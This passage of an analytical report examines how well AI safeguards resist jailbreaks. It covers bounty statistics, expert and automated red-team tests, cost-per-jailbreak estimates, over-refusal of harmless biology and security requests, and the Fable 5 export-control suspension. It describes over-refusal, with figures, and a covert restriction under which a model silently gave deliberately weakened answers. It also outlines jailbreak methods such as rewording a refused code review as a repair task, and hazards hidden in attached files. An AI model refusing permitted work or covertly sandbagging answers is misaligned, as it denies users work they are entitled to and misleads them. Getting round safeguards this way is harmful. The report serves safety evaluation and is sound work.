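Suppose the first two systems were equally easy to break. Participants sent 695,000 of the 921,000 queries to the first one, so each of the 15 vulnerabilities had a 75.5% chance of turning up there and a 24.5% chance of turning up in the second. The probability that the second would have two or fewer is

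P(*K* ≤ 2) = Σₖ₌₀² C(15, *k*) · 0.245ᵏ · 0.755¹⁵⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.25

If the new design made no difference, a split at least as favourable to it as 13 to 2 would occur about a quarter of the time. The same calculation for the first and last systems, with a split of 13 to 1, gives about 15% of the time. Only one weakness was found in the production system, but at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as about 24 per million queries, which is higher than the rate measured for the oldest system.

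The evidence is stronger if the three newer systems are treated as one group. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old design. If the true rates were equal, a result this favourable to the newer systems would occur about 4.5% of the time. But the grouping was chosen after the results were known, and the calculation assumes that the vulnerabilities are independent, although one skilled participant may have found several. The newer design is probably better, mainly because it fixes a known flaw, but the size of the improvement is very uncertain. The counts also provide almost no evidence about which of the three newer systems is best.

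Anthropic also changed the rules for the last two systems. It replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants the old ones and their grading rubrics to practise on, and raised the top reward to $35,000. These changes should have helped the attackers, which would make the low rates more impressive. But Anthropic also cut the reward for attacks that answered only some of the questions. This may have made people less willing to develop or report an attack that answered six or seven, which still counts as a high-risk vulnerability.

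Discovery times are even harder to compare, because the fastest of 13 discoveries will usually be quicker than a single discovery, even if both systems are equally strong. The production system had the longest minimum time of the four, but those 30 hours were the time taken to find the only weakness found in it.

The bounty programme also missed attacks that other people found. No participant reported a jailbreak that got the two-stage cascade to answer every question in about as much detail as an unguarded model would. But *Constitutional Classifiers++* discloses in a footnote that experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for that system, using automated tools and substantial effort.

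### What a specialist can do in a day

By December 2025, when the UK's AI Security Institute published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its red-teamers had found a universal jailbreak for every system they had tested. These attacks reliably produced forbidden answers about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

The institute also compared how long the work took on two leading models, released six months apart, using requests for help with biological misuse.

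| | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Expert time needed | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Kind of attack | Publicly known | New and complex |
| Requests that it worked on | 98% | 89% |

This is the source of the widely repeated fortyfold increase in effort. The increase is a sign of progress, because a publicly available technique was no longer enough. But the figure compares only two systems, in the area where developers have worked hardest, and it measures the time needed to discover an attack, not to reuse one. The institute expects a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack.

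An expert's seven hours can't be compared directly with the 1,736 hours in Anthropic's programme, because the institute did not name its two models and its tests differed from Anthropic's. Still, this result and the experts' success in breaking the two-stage cascade suggest that skill and tools matter more than the number of people or hours. A long bounty with no universal jailbreak mostly shows that a system can withstand the kind of people who enter bounties.

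The institute also found that progress was uneven. A universal jailbreak for biological requests took 30 minutes on one recent model and more than ten times as long on another company's. Some systems answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak.

More capable models were not reliably harder to break. The institute compared models' scores on difficult science questions with how well they had resisted attacks in a public competition, and the scores explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). It concluded that robustness depends mainly on how much effort a company puts into building and testing its defences. A more capable model can be easier to attack, for example if it understands a language or encoding that the weaker model monitoring it does not.

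### The same 1,500 attacks on four companies' models

FAR.AI's July 2026 comparison shows the differences between companies more clearly because it used the same attacks on every model. Timm and colleagues collected 67 common jailbreak techniques, mostly from published research, code repositories and online forums. They rewrote most of them because developers tend to block exact copies of popular prompts. The team's rules for combining the techniques allow more than 100 million possible attacks.

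The team drew 1,000 of these at random. An experienced red-teamer built another 500 by choosing combinations that tend to work in practice, without tailoring them to any one model. The harmful requests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. The table shows how many attacks reached the 75% cut-off for a universal jailbreak in at least one of these areas.

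| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random attacks | Universal, of 500 expert-built attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

With 95% confidence, between 5.0% and 8.0% of random attacks are universal on Grok 4.5 and between 1.1% and 2.8% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so chance probably doesn't explain the difference between the models. The expert's choices made a much bigger difference. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert-built attacks were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46.2% and 1.8%.

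Random attacks nevertheless did best in almost the same subject areas as expert-built attacks, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across the two weaker models and five subject areas. A developer could therefore use random testing, which takes little effort, to decide which subjects need work, though it would badly underestimate how often a skilled attacker succeeds.

Protection also varied by subject area within each of the weaker models. Random attacks found no universal jailbreak for biology on either one. The expert-built attacks produced ten for biology on the previous model, Grok 4.3, but none on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, they produced about as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3, or more. This fits the AI Security Institute's view that safeguards improve where a company works on them. The biology result is somewhat uncertain, because FAR.AI's graders missed a third of successful biological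 attacks.

Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI, also had no universal jailbreaks in either set, matching the two strongest results among the newest releases.

### How FAR.AI calculates a price

FAR.AI's most quoted figures are the average costs of finding a universal jailbreak, $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The team calculated each average by dividing what it spent testing random attacks on the model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The figures imply total spending of about $3,650 on Grok 4.5 and $5,000 on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

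A real attacker needs only one jailbreak and doesn't know in advance which candidate will work. Timm and colleagues therefore also model an attacker who takes candidates in random order. This attacker screens each one on eight requests, as FAR.AI did, and then tests any survivor on about 100 to confirm that it is universal. The expected cost is roughly

cost ≈ price per query × queries per candidate × candidates tried before one works

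The full formula assigns a higher cost when the successful attacks are close variants of each other, because finding one of ten similar attacks is harder than finding one of ten unrelated ones. The table gives the resulting costs by subject.

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | Over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
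| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | Over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |

The launch announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, gives a price of $24 for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain, far below the $206 given here. The $24 figure presumably comes from the simple division.

For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, neither method gives an ordinary estimate, because there were no successes to count. FAR.AI uses a statistical limit instead. If a share *p* of all possible attacks worked, the chance that 1,000 random ones would all fail is

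(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰

Zero successes in 1,000 attempts rules out a success rate much above 0.3% with 95% confidence, because a rate of about 0.3% would produce no successes 5% of the time. A lower rate remains possible. Since the techniques combine in more than 100 million ways, a rate of 0.3% would mean the sample missed more than 300,000 universal jailbreaks.

The figure of $14,200 is the lowest cost consistent with this limit. It is the same for both unbroken models in every subject, and for the two weaker models in biology, so it reflects how much testing FAR.AI did. It doesn't show whether Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are equally strong, or how far the cost of breaking either one exceeds $14,200.

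FAR.AI describes the gap between models as more than a hundredfold, which is true if one compares $58 with $14,200. For the modelled attacker, Grok 4.5's median price across the five subjects is $164, so the gap is at least 87-fold. If the attacker skips the quick first test and checks every candidate in full, the median rises to $925 and the minimum gap falls to about 15-fold. The models ranked in the same order under every setting the team tried, so the ranking is much more reliable than the size of the gap.

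All the prices are also for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. Someone without it would have to build one or find attacks some other way.

### A minimum standard

FAR.AI turned the test into a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets the standard if reasonable, up-to-date safeguards stop any known or easily found attack of these types from reliably producing usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. By this test, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did well, and Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell short.

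The case for such a standard is that companies otherwise tend to compare a model only with its own predecessor, which shows whether the model has improved but not whether it is as well protected as its competitors. Competitors' safeguards matter because an attacker refused by one model can try another, so strong safeguards on Claude do little to stop someone who can get equally good help from Grok for $58.

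FAR.AI argues that the weaker companies could close the gap with methods others have already published and used. It recommends filters on requests and answers, activation probes, monitoring of the model's hidden reasoning, training that stops users from overriding the developer's instructions, and tests that combine several attack techniques. It attributes the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences of this kind.

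Meeting the standard is weak evidence that a model can resist a determined attacker, because FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks. These require a separate search against each live model, which would have cost too much, but FAR.AI acknowledges that they can work especially well against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. FAR.AI also tested the models only in plain chat, with at most a few scripted follow-up messages, so the results don't show how the models behave as agents that run software.

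### Results for the newest Claude models

In an internal Anthropic test, an automated attacker had up to 400 turns to try to get Claude Fable 5 to carry out offensive cybersecurity tasks. Whenever the safeguards blocked the attacker, it could return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. According to SC Media, the attacker succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8.

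Opus 4.8 is one of the models for which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak. The two tests measured different things, because Anthropic's attacker tried to complete individual tasks, some as simple as encrypting files on a remote server, while FAR.AI looked for one method that worked on most requests. Still, an adaptive attacker succeeded more than half the time against a model that had withstood all 1,500 fixed attacks. A model can therefore pass the Minimal Standard and still be seriously weak against persistent attackers.

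Fable 5 did about ten times better than Opus 4.8 in this test. Anthropic added that it had not yet seen a successful jailbreak of its production system on more complex and realistic tasks. According to Anthropic's system card, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks when the classifiers are working, because Opus 4.8 answers the requests that the classifiers catch. An attacker who got past the classifiers would reach a much more capable model.

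In a public bug bounty before Fable 5's release, participants made about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. They found no universal jailbreak, though two of their attacks worked on specific tasks. SecurityWeek reported that independent red-teamers found no critical bypass either.

The bounty was too small to show that Fable 5 is safer than Anthropic's older systems. Participants in the earlier series found four universal jailbreaks in 695,000 queries against the separate classifiers. At that rate, 100,000 attempts would produce 0.58 universal jailbreaks on average, with a 56% chance of producing none, so even the oldest of the four systems would probably have passed a bounty of this size. The comparison is rough because the two programmes covered different subjects and may have used different definitions, but detecting an improvement would require a much larger programme.

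Events after the release support this caution. Fable 5 was off the market for a time because of a jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls. It returned with a new classifier that blocks the technique "in over 99% of cases", according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). FAR.AI tested Fable 5 after its return, in the week of 13 July, so the result applies to the strengthened version, not the one that went through the bounty.

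Anthropic has since replaced Fable 5 twice. In the system card for Fable 5.1, it reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, but this is hard to weigh without knowing how many attempts were made and how skilled the people making them were. Anthropic also chose a wider safety margin than it otherwise might have, because the new model is more capable at cybersecurity and the classifiers still need to become more robust.

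Comparisons with OpenAI have the same problem. SecureBio found that GPT-6.2 Astra with its full safeguards refused every request in one biological test, but this result can't be converted into weaknesses found per million queries or per hour of expert work.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable 5.2 is open to everyone and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos 5.2. A universal jailbreak of Fable 5.2 in either field would give an ordinary customer much of what Anthropic reserves for vetted organisations.

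## What do strict safeguards cost legitimate users?

Lowering a classifier's threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. Since nearly all users are honest, even a tiny error rate affects many of them.

### Why most flags are wrong

If 1 exchange in 100,000 is malicious, ten million exchanges include 100 malicious ones. The table shows how a hypothetical classifier would handle that traffic at four thresholds.

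| Threshold | Attacks caught | Harmless exchanges flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 80 of 100 | 1,000 (0.01%) | 7.4% |
| 0.7 | 95 of 100 | 5,000 (0.05%) | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 98 of 100 | 50,000 (0.5%) | 0.2% |
| 0.3 | 99 of 100 | 300,000 (3%) | 0.03% |

Each successive reduction in the threshold flags more harmless exchanges for each extra attack caught. Lowering it from 0.9 to 0.7 flags about 270 more harmless exchanges per extra attack, while lowering it from 0.5 to 0.3 flags 250,000 more to catch a single attack.

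At 0.7 the classifier looks accurate, since it catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags only one harmless exchange in 2,000. Yet fewer than 2% of its flags are right, because harmless exchanges are so much more common. In general,

share of flags that are right = π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*)

where π is the share of exchanges that are malicious, *r* is the share of those that the classifier catches, and *f* is the share of harmless exchanges that it flags. For half the flags to be right in this example, *f* would have to fall to about 0.001%, one-fiftieth of its value.

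A flag this unreliable may justify withholding one answer, but not an automatic ban. If every flag came from a different account, banning people on their first flag would remove about 53 honest users for each attacker. Human review would prevent most of those mistakes, but at five minutes per flag it would take 425 hours, or about four and a half hours for each real attack.

Other evidence about an account makes a flag more informative. Among accounts where 1 exchange in 100 is malicious, 95% of the same classifier's flags would be correct, so reviewers should start with accounts that already look suspicious. Counting flags is a less reliable way to find those accounts, because a virologist's honest questions may trigger the classifier every day. Anthropic also uses "account trust signals" to reduce wrongful blocks on Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

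### What an average refusal rate hides

Anthropic's 2025 classifiers refused 0.38% of real traffic, and the production system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* refused 0.05%. Little of that drop came from the new design, because a later version of the older design already refused only 0.073%. The production system refused slightly more traffic than the exchange classifier (0.038%) and the two-stage cascade (0.036%), but it used far less compute.

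These figures include correct refusals. But if attacks are as rare as in the example above, nearly all the refusals were mistakes.

An average refusal rate over all traffic also hides which users are refused most. If biologists sent one request in 1,000 and received all the refusals, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean that the system refused half of their requests.

Tests of Claude Fable 5 soon after its launch in June 2026 found that its safeguards' blocks were concentrated in certain subjects. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes how the testing company Vals AI scored the model in two ways, first letting the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answer the blocked questions, then counting every block as a failure. Counting blocks as failures lowered the overall score only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but it lowered the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level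 science questions, from 93.18% to 55.56%. Vals AI also reported that the safeguards blocked nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a test published under a pseudonym, used 15 exam questions from each of eight subjects. Fable 5's safeguards blocked 43 of the 120 questions, including all 15 in high-school biology and 11 of 15 in virology, but none in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security. One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. Fifteen questions per subject are too few to estimate block rates precisely.

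Most of the biology blocks were probably deliberate, although the test's author treats them as classifier errors. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) states that the company intentionally launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked.

### The safety margin on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, as a "safety margin". It says this margin was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four categories, and the table shows how it intended to treat each one when Fable 5 returned to the market in July.

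| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, evading antivirus software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised attacks on a client's systems), writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic has better ways to identify legitimate users |
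| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing malware, training courses | Allow, though some false positives remain |

The safety margin covers much of the low-risk category and some benign requests. High-risk dual-use requests are harder to handle because many security professionals make them in their daily work, and the prompt alone can't show whether they have permission.

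The boundary between high and low risk depends partly on other companies' models. If a competitor releases a model that can find a certain kind of flaw, asking Fable 5 to find that kind of flaw may become low-risk.

At launch, Anthropic estimated that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure includes correct blocks, so the share of sessions with harmless requests blocked must be smaller. The estimate isn't comparable with the 0.05% refusal rate, because a session can contain many requests and Fable 5's classifiers cover more subjects. For example, if each request has an independent 0.1% chance of triggering a block, a session of 50 requests has a 4.9% chance of at least one. The estimate also predates the classifier that Anthropic added for the model's return, which flagged harmless coding and debugging more often.

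Anthropic has since narrowed the safeguards. In August it retrained the biology classifier on a constitution that describes permitted uses in more detail. In Anthropic's tests, the retrained classifier sent about 85% fewer biology-related requests to a weaker model. People asking about symptoms, laboratory results or coursework benefited most, because requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model.

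Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Some of that reduction came from a policy change that lets Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities but not write exploits for them. Neither percentage shows whether the narrower safeguards also let through more harmful requests.

### Hidden limits on AI development

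Fable 5 notified users when its safeguards blocked a cybersecurity or biology request. But when the system detected a request about advanced AI development, such as building infrastructure to train large models, Fable 5 gave a deliberately weakened answer without notifying the user. The model's 319-page system card disclosed this restriction. Anthropic estimated that it affected about 0.03% of traffic (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Fortune).

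Criticism began within hours of the launch. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, objected to losing access for his research in an "under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype used to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic could use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same.

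The next day Goldman reported that Anthropic had apologised and would make the restriction visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson said, adding that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers. The restriction remains, and Anthropic now lists a narrow set of AI development tasks that Fable models may pass to Opus 5, notifying the user when they do.

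Like a vague refusal, a hidden restriction gives attackers less information, but it can harm honest users more. A researcher who receives a deliberately poor answer may abandon a good idea or publish a misleading comparison of models. They also can't report a false positive they don't know about, so the developer loses information it needs to correct the classifier.

### Weaker models and verified users

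When a blocked request goes to a weaker model, the user loses little if that model can do the job. On GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 still scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions. The loss may be greater on long tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, another test described in *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards diverted work to Opus 4.8, though those tasks may also have been harder.

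Users of Anthropic's apps can turn off automatic switching and edit a blocked message instead. If they switch back to Fable without editing the message, it may trigger another block because it is still in the conversation.

Honest users may even pay for requests that are blocked by mistake. Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before the model produces any output, in order to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. The charges apply to blocks for biology, AI development and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). Anthropic says false positives are least common in these categories.

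Verified access deals more directly with the fact that honest and malicious users may need the same help. If vetting makes malicious requests rarer within a group, a developer can raise the threshold for that group. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access for security work:

- Ordinary users get GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, which refuse to produce a working demonstration of a published vulnerability.
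- Verified defenders can get that demonstration for testing in an authorised environment, but not help running it against a live target.
- A smaller group gets GPT-5.5-Cyber, which can also help with authorised attacks on live systems.

The Cyber version is mainly more permissive, not more capable. Its users face stronger identity checks and closer monitoring. From June 2026, OpenAI required individuals with the most permissive access to use phishing-resistant login protection, because an attacker who steals a verified account gains its permissions.

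Anthropic takes a similar approach with Claude Mythos, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Vetted organisations can use the model through verification programmes. The Cyber Verification Program is for security teams, and the Life Sciences Verification Program relaxes the biology safeguards for professional research but keeps the others.

Verification helps only users the developer is willing and able to approve. When Mythos 5.1 came out in September, only certain US organisations could use it. Anthropic also offered a plan for academic laboratories whose lead researchers it had verified, but biologists and chemists on that plan could use only its weaker Opus models.

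### The case against over-blocking

Tests of ordinary chatbots have documented over-refusal for years. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) describes XSTest, which used 250 safe prompts to show that models refuse harmless requests whose wording resembles something dangerous. OR-Bench later tested 32 models on 80,000 prompts. *BioTIER* (2026) reports, as its main finding, a strong correlation between blocking harmful prompts and wrongly rejecting harmless ones. But it cites FalseReject, which found that training models to reason through harmless requests that seem dangerous can reduce over-refusal without making the models less safe.

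Critics can point to evidence that biology filters obstruct honest researchers while missing disguised dangers. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) compared 61 routine research tasks with 46 fictional tasks that concealed a hazard. One routine task was to design molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, as researchers do when developing antivenom. One hazardous task was to help produce an unnamed protein, and only the attached sequence file showed that it was a toxin.

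The 16 combinations of models and agent software refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly all of them refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. Most refusals came from the companies' filters, before the model had examined the data. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model declined another 4%.

The benchmark's design accounts for part of this result. Its hazardous tasks deliberately avoid alarming words, while its routine tasks are full of them, so the comparison doesn't show how filters handle openly harmful requests. Wintermute and colleagues also argue that filters respond to surface wording, because systems that refused more routine tasks also refused more hazardous ones (a correlation of 0.91). The same pattern could arise if some companies are stricter about biology in general.

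Another problem is that a high refusal rate doesn't show good judgement. Weidener and colleagues gave 19 models sets of three nearly identical protein-design prompts that differed mainly in how dangerous the target was. The refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. The researchers also measured how well each model distinguished between levels of risk, using Youden's J:

*J* = share of high-risk prompts refused − share of low-risk prompts refused

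A model that refuses 90% of high-risk prompts and 10% of low-risk ones has a *J* of 0.8. A model that refuses 95% and 85% is stricter, but its *J* is only 0.1. Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.787, although it ranked seventh by refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting dual-use requests. But the high-risk prompts were not necessarily malicious. Designing a protein that binds to a toxin can be a step towards a treatment, so refusing to help isn't clearly right.

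Refusals also do more damage when an AI agent carries out a long research project, because one refusal can stop the whole task. If each of 20 steps has an independent 5% chance of refusal, the chance of at least one refusal is 64%.

### The case for caution

Defenders of broad blocking start from how unequal the two errors are. Let *p* be the probability that a request is malicious, *H* the harm that a block would prevent if it is, and *C* the cost of blocking an honest user. Blocking is worthwhile when

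*p* · *H* > (1 − *p*) · *C*

If *H* is a million times *C*, blocking makes sense whenever *p* is above about one in a million. A classifier can then be worth using even if 98% of its flags are wrong.

Anthropic argues that biology is such a case. It says Fable 5 outperforms experts on some complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user significant uplift, meaning help they could not find elsewhere. Useful biology can also involve dangerous steps. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic also cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological or chemical weapons programmes, whose scientists could make a dangerous request look like ordinary research.

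Critics can accept this reasoning but dispute the value of *H*. A block prevents little harm if the attacker can get the same help from another model or hide the hazard in a file that the filter doesn't understand. The *BioSecBench-Refusal* results make the second possibility a serious concern. But they don't show how often a disguised request would give an attacker useful help, and Anthropic itself judges the potential help to be substantial.

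Anthropic also had to choose between blocking broadly and delaying the release. It estimates that waiting for better safeguards would have delayed Fable 5 for everyone by weeks or months, whereas broad blocking let people in other fields use the model immediately. Blocking was the better choice for most users, and the August update eased the burden on students and patients within two months. Professional biologists have waited longer, and even with Fable 5.2 available, Anthropic does not recommend Fable models for professional biology research or drug development.

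## What happens when someone finds a jailbreak?

Developers expect some attacks to succeed, so they also plan how to detect them, stop the people using them and repair the safeguards. Besides live classifiers, Anthropic's May 2025 report on its safeguards lists monitoring of past conversations, a bug bounty, threat intelligence (research into what attackers are doing) and rapid response to new jailbreaks. In June 2026, a dispute over one jailbreak took the company's most capable public model offline for nearly three weeks.

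### Searching past conversations

A live classifier has to decide within moments, but a later review can use a slower, more capable model and read many conversations from the same account together. Suppose a user gets 30 harmful answers over two weeks, and the review has a 10% chance of recognising each one. If the detections are independent, the review has a 96% chance of recognising at least one. In practice the chance is lower, because a disguise that works on one answer tends to work on the others too. If the user needs only one harmful answer, the review has a 90% chance of missing it.

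Once investigators understand a new technique, they can search past conversations for other accounts that used it, check what those users obtained and ban them, but only if the developer has kept the conversations. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* gives this kind of work as a reason for storing Fable 5's traffic for 30 days, and admits that the policy "carries real costs" with customers.

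*Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had introduced a system for businesses that want a provider to store nothing. The system combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. Automated monitoring can catch attacks it recognises at the time, but if investigators learn about a technique later, they have no stored conversations to search for it.

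Banning an account does not stop other people who know the jailbreak from using it. To block the technique, the developer has to change the safeguards.

### Retraining a classifier from one example

In 2024, Alwin Peng and colleagues, including Anthropic researchers, studied how well a developer can repair a safeguard after seeing very few examples of an attack. In their approach, which they called rapid response, a language model writes many variants of an observed jailbreak, and the developer uses these variants to update the defence.

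The researchers compared five ways of doing this. The best one retrained a classifier that reads the user's request. Retraining it on one example of each attack strategy cut the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 on the same strategies and more than 15 on a separate set of unfamiliar variants. An attack that had worked 48% of the time would then work at most 0.2% of the time in its familiar form and 3.2% as an unfamiliar variant.

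The difference between the two figures matters because attackers change their methods after a repair. The unfamiliar variants stood in for such changes, but the test was still static. Rapid response also can't begin until the developer has an example of the jailbreak, so someone who keeps a technique private and uses it sparingly can delay the repair for a long time.

Some developers don't fix jailbreaks even after they become public. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that a published jailbreak for the Chinese company DeepSeek's previous model worked unchanged on its new one, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Attackers with little skill succeeded 98–100% of the time in every subject tested.

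### Bug bounties as a way to get repairs

After a model's release, bug bounties can also give outsiders a permanent place to report what they find. When Fable 5 returned to the market, Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme for reports of jailbreaks that elicit help with cyberattacks. It also said it was creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

Adam Gleave and his co-authors write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only developers of leading models with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many of the leading developers before release, so he has better access than most researchers. Even so, he finds that companies listen but dispute how serious a finding is, set their own timetable for repairs and don't guarantee that they will act.

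If a developer doesn't act on a report, the researcher has few good options. Publishing the technique pressures the developer but also makes the technique available to attackers. The researcher can also go to the government, which is where Amazon took its finding about Fable 5.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. The same day, it gave a few trusted partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials on Thursday night to share a report in which its researchers got past the safeguards. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

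Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's staff who were foreign nationals.

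Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, notes in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) that the US government had never before used export controls to restrict an AI model.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon, and trained a new classifier to block the behaviour described in the report. On 26 June the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

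Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but produces more false positives, and that the answers that still get through may not contain enough detail to help an attacker. The 99% figure doesn't cover attacks adapted to the new classifier. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, also tried the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says they agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

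The controls ended with commitments from Anthropic. *AISN #76*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on future releases and notify it of malicious activity. Anthropic also promised to give government testers early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, and to share fixes with them for independent testing.

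### How serious was the jailbreak?

Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and created Microsoft's first bug bounties. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that she appears to be the only outside expert to have read it. The researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. When Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, they asked it to repair the code instead. Through several manual steps, they then turned the results into scripts that test whether the repairs work.

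Moussouris argues that this is ordinary defensive work, not a bypass, but Anthropic describes one result as code that demonstrated how to exploit a flaw. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a script that tests a security fix often has to trigger the flaw. The dispute is partly about dual use, since the same script can help a defender confirm that a fix works and help an attacker break into a system without it.

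Anthropic's main evidence is a comparison with weaker models. Several, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. All eight models Anthropic tested could produce the exploit demonstration, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If an attacker could already get this help elsewhere, taking Fable 5 offline would have prevented little harm.

The government has given only a partial public explanation, and its directive contained no details of the security concern. Sources told Axios that Amazon's report showed access to parts of Mythos that pose a threat to national security. An administration official said that other companies' models did not pose this kind of threat because they had not passed the bar Mythos set. Another source, familiar with the government's thinking, blamed Anthropic's "lack of seriousness" and said the controls would never have happened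 if the company had fixed the flaw or paused access. CNAS says the administration attributed the report to a "highly credible trusted partner".

These statements explain why officials worried about the model and distrusted the company's response, but they don't address the finding that weaker models could do the same. Senator Mark Warner, quoted by CyberScoop, questioned whether national security was the real motive, given the administration's open hostility to Anthropic.

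Still, Anthropic's comparison doesn't fully settle the matter, because it leaves open the more important question of whether the same technique would have worked on a flaw that only Fable 5 could find. Amazon's researchers used flaws that were already public or that they had planted themselves, so it isn't surprising that weaker models could find them too. Reproducing the report's examples on other models tests only what the researchers obtained, not what else the technique could have made Fable 5 produce.

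Moussouris's judgement is useful but not fully independent. Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, though she told a journalist quoted in Willison (2026) that the company was not paying her. Dozens of security experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. By her account, they had not read the report, so their support shows how much they value such models for defence but is not evidence of how severe this jailbreak was.

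She also predicted that any attempt to block the behaviour would make the model worse for defenders. The new classifier's extra false positives partly support her prediction.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

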